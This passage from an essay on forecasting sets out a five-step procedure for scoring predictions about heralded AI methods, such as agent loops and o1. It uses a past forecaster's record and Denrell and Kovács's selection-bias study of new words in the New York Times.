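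His record also shows why predictions need precise wording. He expected a conversational agent that carried long-term context and avoided repetitive patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployment in 2025. In January 2024 he wrote that half of this had happened, because ChatGPT didn't fall into recognisable patterns but had no updatable memory beyond its recent text. By 2026 he had marked himself as too optimistic. Separate predictions for context and repetition would have been easier to score. His prediction about "the next big thing" is even harder to score, because he named no method and decided afterwards which one had fulfilled it.

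For heralded AI methods, a procedure could have five steps.

1. **Fix the definition.** The forecaster writes down how large and how general a gain must be. One possible rule is that a method must eliminate half the errors of the best earlier model on three of five named tests. By that rule o1 would have qualified, because it eliminated more than half of GPT-4o's errors on two mathematics tests and one science test, but it fell well short on two broader tests. A rule requiring four of five would have excluded it. Anyone who sets the rule after seeing the results can choose the answer.
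2. **List the candidates.** The list should include every method that meets an entry rule, such as a public prediction of a large gain by a named researcher or company in one of ten chosen publications. The compiler's own opinion of the method shouldn't matter.
3. **Record the claim and its deadline.** Agent loops would need at least two entries, one for the prediction of amazing results within about a year and one for the comparison with self-driving cars, which allowed a decade. If a claim has no date, the forecaster assigns one by a standard rule, perhaps three years.
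4. **Score every entry.** Two people who didn't compile the list should score it separately when each deadline passes, including the methods nobody mentions any more. Late successes go in a second column. Additions that never appeared on the list count towards the addition rate but not the hit rate.
5. **Calculate both rates with their uncertainty.** With four successes in 20, the hit rate is 20% with a standard error of about nine points. The forecaster should multiply it only by the number of new candidates that pass the same entry rule.

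Step 2 has to come before the outcomes because a fair list is very hard to reconstruct later. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, avoided the problem by tracking all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2006. "iPod" and "Taliban" became common, but only 3.3% of the words reached ten mentions a year. Denrell and Kovács kept even the misspellings, because picking out the serious candidates afterwards would probably introduce a bias.

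They also showed that analysing only words that had become popular and then faded leads to an overestimate of how much one rise in popularity leads to another. A list of once-famous AI methods could likewise make early excitement, such as AutoGPT's 100,000 stars in three weeks, look like a better sign of lasting interest than it is.

The AI equivalent of tracking every word is tracking every published method, which would produce a huge list and a tiny hit rate. A narrower entry rule makes the work manageable, but the hit rate then applies only to methods that pass that rule. At the rate in the invented example, a new list will take eight years to reach 20 entries, and the last deadlines will pass later still. A faster but less reliable option is to apply the entry rule to old newspapers and conference programmes, and to include every claim that qualifies before checking how any of them turned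 out.
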